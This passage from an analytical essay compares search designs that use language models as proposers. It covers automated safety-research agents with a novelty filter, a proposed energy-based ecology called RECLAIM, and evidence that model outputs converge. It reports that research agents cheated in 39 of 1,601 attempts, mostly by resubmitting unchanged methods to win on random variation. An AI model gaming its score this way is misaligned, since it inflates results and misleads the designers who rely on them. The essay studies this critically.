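For two faults, sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues then added a novelty filter. A second model, Claude Sonnet 5, searched the web for earlier work and rated each proposal from 1 to 100 for how surprising it was. Only proposals rated above 60 went on to training. The benchmarks and scoring method stayed the same.

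| | Sycophancy | Power seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty of the winning method, no filter | 39 | 42 |
| Novelty of the winning method, with filter | 64 | 66 |
| Novelty of the human idea | 36 | 41 |
| Benchmark score with the filter | Higher | About the same |
| Safety in a separate audit, with the filter | Worse | Much better |

Novelty was almost certain to rise, because the filter rejected everything less surprising. The more informative result is that the benchmark score didn't fall, so good methods evidently existed outside the range that the agents usually proposed. The audit, in which another AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, gave opposite results for the two faults, so a more novel method didn't necessarily work more widely.

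Unlike in novelty search, novelty here determined only which proposals could compete, and the winner still depended on benchmark results. Adding a preference for novelty to a search therefore doesn't remove its objective.

The agents' occasional cheating shows how strongly a fixed score can influence their behavior. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method because random variation might give it a better score. This can raise the score used for selection, but it doesn't serve the designers' purpose.

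### A design said to have no metric

*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (Zare, May 2026) calls for an "OMEGA Shift" from optimisation to emergence and proposes a simulated ecology called RECLAIM. Zare argues that novelty search merely swaps one objective for another, whereas RECLAIM "eliminates optimization metrics entirely".

The ecology would contain many small neural networks, called units, that live on a grid and try to predict streams of data. Each has a store of energy, E, which changes at every step:

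E(next step) = E + α · C · V − β · K − γ

V is the amount of data the unit processes, K is the cost of its computing, and γ is a fixed charge for staying alive. The researcher chooses α, β and γ before the start. C measures how economically the unit predicts:

C = (size of the input / number of active nodes) · e^(−error)

A unit whose energy reaches zero disappears, and one that has saved enough can make a slightly altered copy of itself.

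Suppose the input has 20 numbers. A unit with five active nodes and an error of 0.1 gets C = 4 × 0.905, or 3.62. A unit with ten active nodes and perfect predictions gets C = 2. If they process the same amount of data, the first gains more energy although its predictions are worse. The researcher has therefore decided in advance how much accuracy a unit may give up to use fewer nodes.

RECLAIM has no particular network or skill as a fixed target, but it does have a selection quantity, because energy determines which units survive and reproduce. Zare concedes that the energy equation formally serves as a fitness function. An observer could also interpret the units' behaviour as having the goal of predicting the data with as few active nodes as possible.

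Zare's defence is that the equation works like gravity rather than like a teacher marking an exam. It refers to no human goal, so there is nothing for a unit to exploit. The paper's own safeguards weaken this defence. Zare worries that units might "game" the equation by shrinking to a single node or memorising short patterns, and proposes settings that would make these strategies unprofitable. Under gravity there are no wrong ways to fall. These strategies count as gaming only because the designer wants something else, namely intelligence. (The condition meant to stop units from shrinking also leaves out V, so a unit that processed enough data might still profit from it.)

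A narrower claim is reasonable. No person would judge the units' output, so the units couldn't gain by flattering anyone. That removes one kind of objective, but not optimisation metrics in general.

The paper presents a theoretical framework with six predictions, such as that units will learn to avoid random noise, and leaves the experiments to a later paper. Nobody has yet tested whether RECLAIM would produce a wide range of abilities or only simple ways of staying alive, a risk that Zare acknowledges.

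### Language models as a source of proposals

The five designs place their fixed preferences in different parts:

| Design | Proposes | Keeps | Scores | A run can't change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-editing agents | An agent with a frozen language model | Agents that can still edit code | Coding tests | The model, the tests, the archive rules |
| Image-novelty search | A full list of rule sets | The best-scoring ones | Similarity according to CLIP | CLIP, the family of simulations |
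| Evolving rewards | Two language-model roles | Rewards on which no other policy does better | The population's own rewards | The survival rule, the prompts, the environment |
| Automated researchers with filter | Language-model agents | Sufficiently novel methods, ranked | Safety benchmarks | The benchmarks, the novelty threshold |
| Energy ecology (not built) | Random changes | Units with energy left | The energy equation | The equation and its constants |

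Language models generate the candidates in three of the four designs that researchers have built. The models' preferences matter because a scorer can choose only among the candidates it receives.

The best-known measurement of these preferences is *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues. They collected about 26,000 real requests that have many good answers and examined more than 70 language models. In one test, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time. The answers formed two main groups, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

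Jiang and colleagues also converted answers into lists of numbers and scored how similar they were, with 1 meaning identical. In 79% of cases, answers by the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Using several models therefore adds less variety than one might expect.

Some of this similarity is unavoidable, because answers to the same request share a topic. Comparing models with people helps to separate this from similarity that comes from the models themselves. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett (2025) gave standard creativity tests to people and to many language models. The models' answers were much more alike than the people's.

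The automated researchers are a newer example from technical work, though the evidence covers only one model. Of their methods for sycophancy, 98% trained the small model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Of those for power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this pattern to the methods that dominate the published literature.

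They also tried to widen the search for methods against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safety training. They gave each of five agents a different human idea to start from, and sorted the resulting methods into eight families. With eight families, entropy, the measure of spread from earlier, could be at most 3 bits. It began at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when all five agents shared one idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs entropy was near 0.4 bits, which is roughly the value when ten of every 11 methods belong to the same family.

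The language model may not be the only cause of the narrowing. The agents also read the same survey of the literature and could see each other's scores. On two faults they switched to another family of methods when it scored better, so some of the narrowing was a response to the objective. The narrowing didn't obviously hurt their scores, since the variety of ideas had no clear relation to the score across the ten faults.

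### The case that language models are broad

However, there is a good case that a language model is the broadest useful bias yet available. It has learned from a large part of human writing, so it can propose a coding tool, a card game or a training method without anyone building a new search for each. Zhang and colleagues describe such models as versatile engines for generating new behaviour in many domains. Random changes to a program mostly break it, and Bolouri and colleagues give this as a reason for using a language model to write their rewards.

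This is compatible with *Artificial Hivemind*, which measured variety within a single request, whereas the case for breadth is about what a model can do across requests. A model can be narrow on each request and broad across all of them, like the search that hits a different target each day. A search that keeps sending similar prompts will get the narrow behaviour, but it can use more of the model's range by varying them.

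A language model can also strongly prefer some outputs without excluding the others. It gives almost every continuation some probability, though common sampling settings, including the one used for the metaphors about time, discard the least likely words. The novelty filter shows that a model can sometimes produce unusual proposals when the system requires them. The Planner in Habitats likewise raised diversity without changing the language model.

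The choice of model can matter as much as the prompts. Bolouri and colleagues ran the card game with three Gemini models. The strongest, Gemini 4 Argon, reached a final diversity of 0.80, while Gemini 3.5 Flash reached about 0.49 and the newer Gemini 3.8 Flash about 0.38. Policies learned their own rewards almost perfectly with all three models.

A more optimistic explanation of the similarity between models is that they are all learning the same world. Kumar and colleagues mention the hypothesis that large models are converging on a shared representation of reality. If they are, CLIP would be a better judge of novelty. But the hypothesis explains agreement about facts better than agreement about metaphors, such as comparing time to a river, because nothing about time makes a river the right comparison.

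Similarity between models also weakens the checks in these systems. One Claude model rated the novelty of another's proposals, though it could also search the web for earlier work. If both models tend to overlook the same kinds of idea, the gap will not show in either the proposals or the ratings.

### Measured and asserted breadth

Most of the measured comparisons change only one part of a system, such as the Planner, the language model or the starting ideas. The comparison of people with language models is an exception, but it covers short creativity tests rather than long searches. The experiments with and without an archive measured coding scores, so they don't show whether the archive broadened the range of agents.

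The claim that language models are the broadest useful source of proposals is still unproven. None of these experiments gives a language model, random mutation and a group of people the same number of tries in one domain and counts the different results. The result would depend on what the experimenters counted. Random mutation would probably produce the most distinct pieces of text, since hardly any two random edits are the same. If the experimenters counted only programs that run and behave differently, the language model would probably produce many more than random mutation. It is harder to guess how the model would compare with people, because people gave more varied answers in the creativity tests but can't write thousands of programs in an afternoon.
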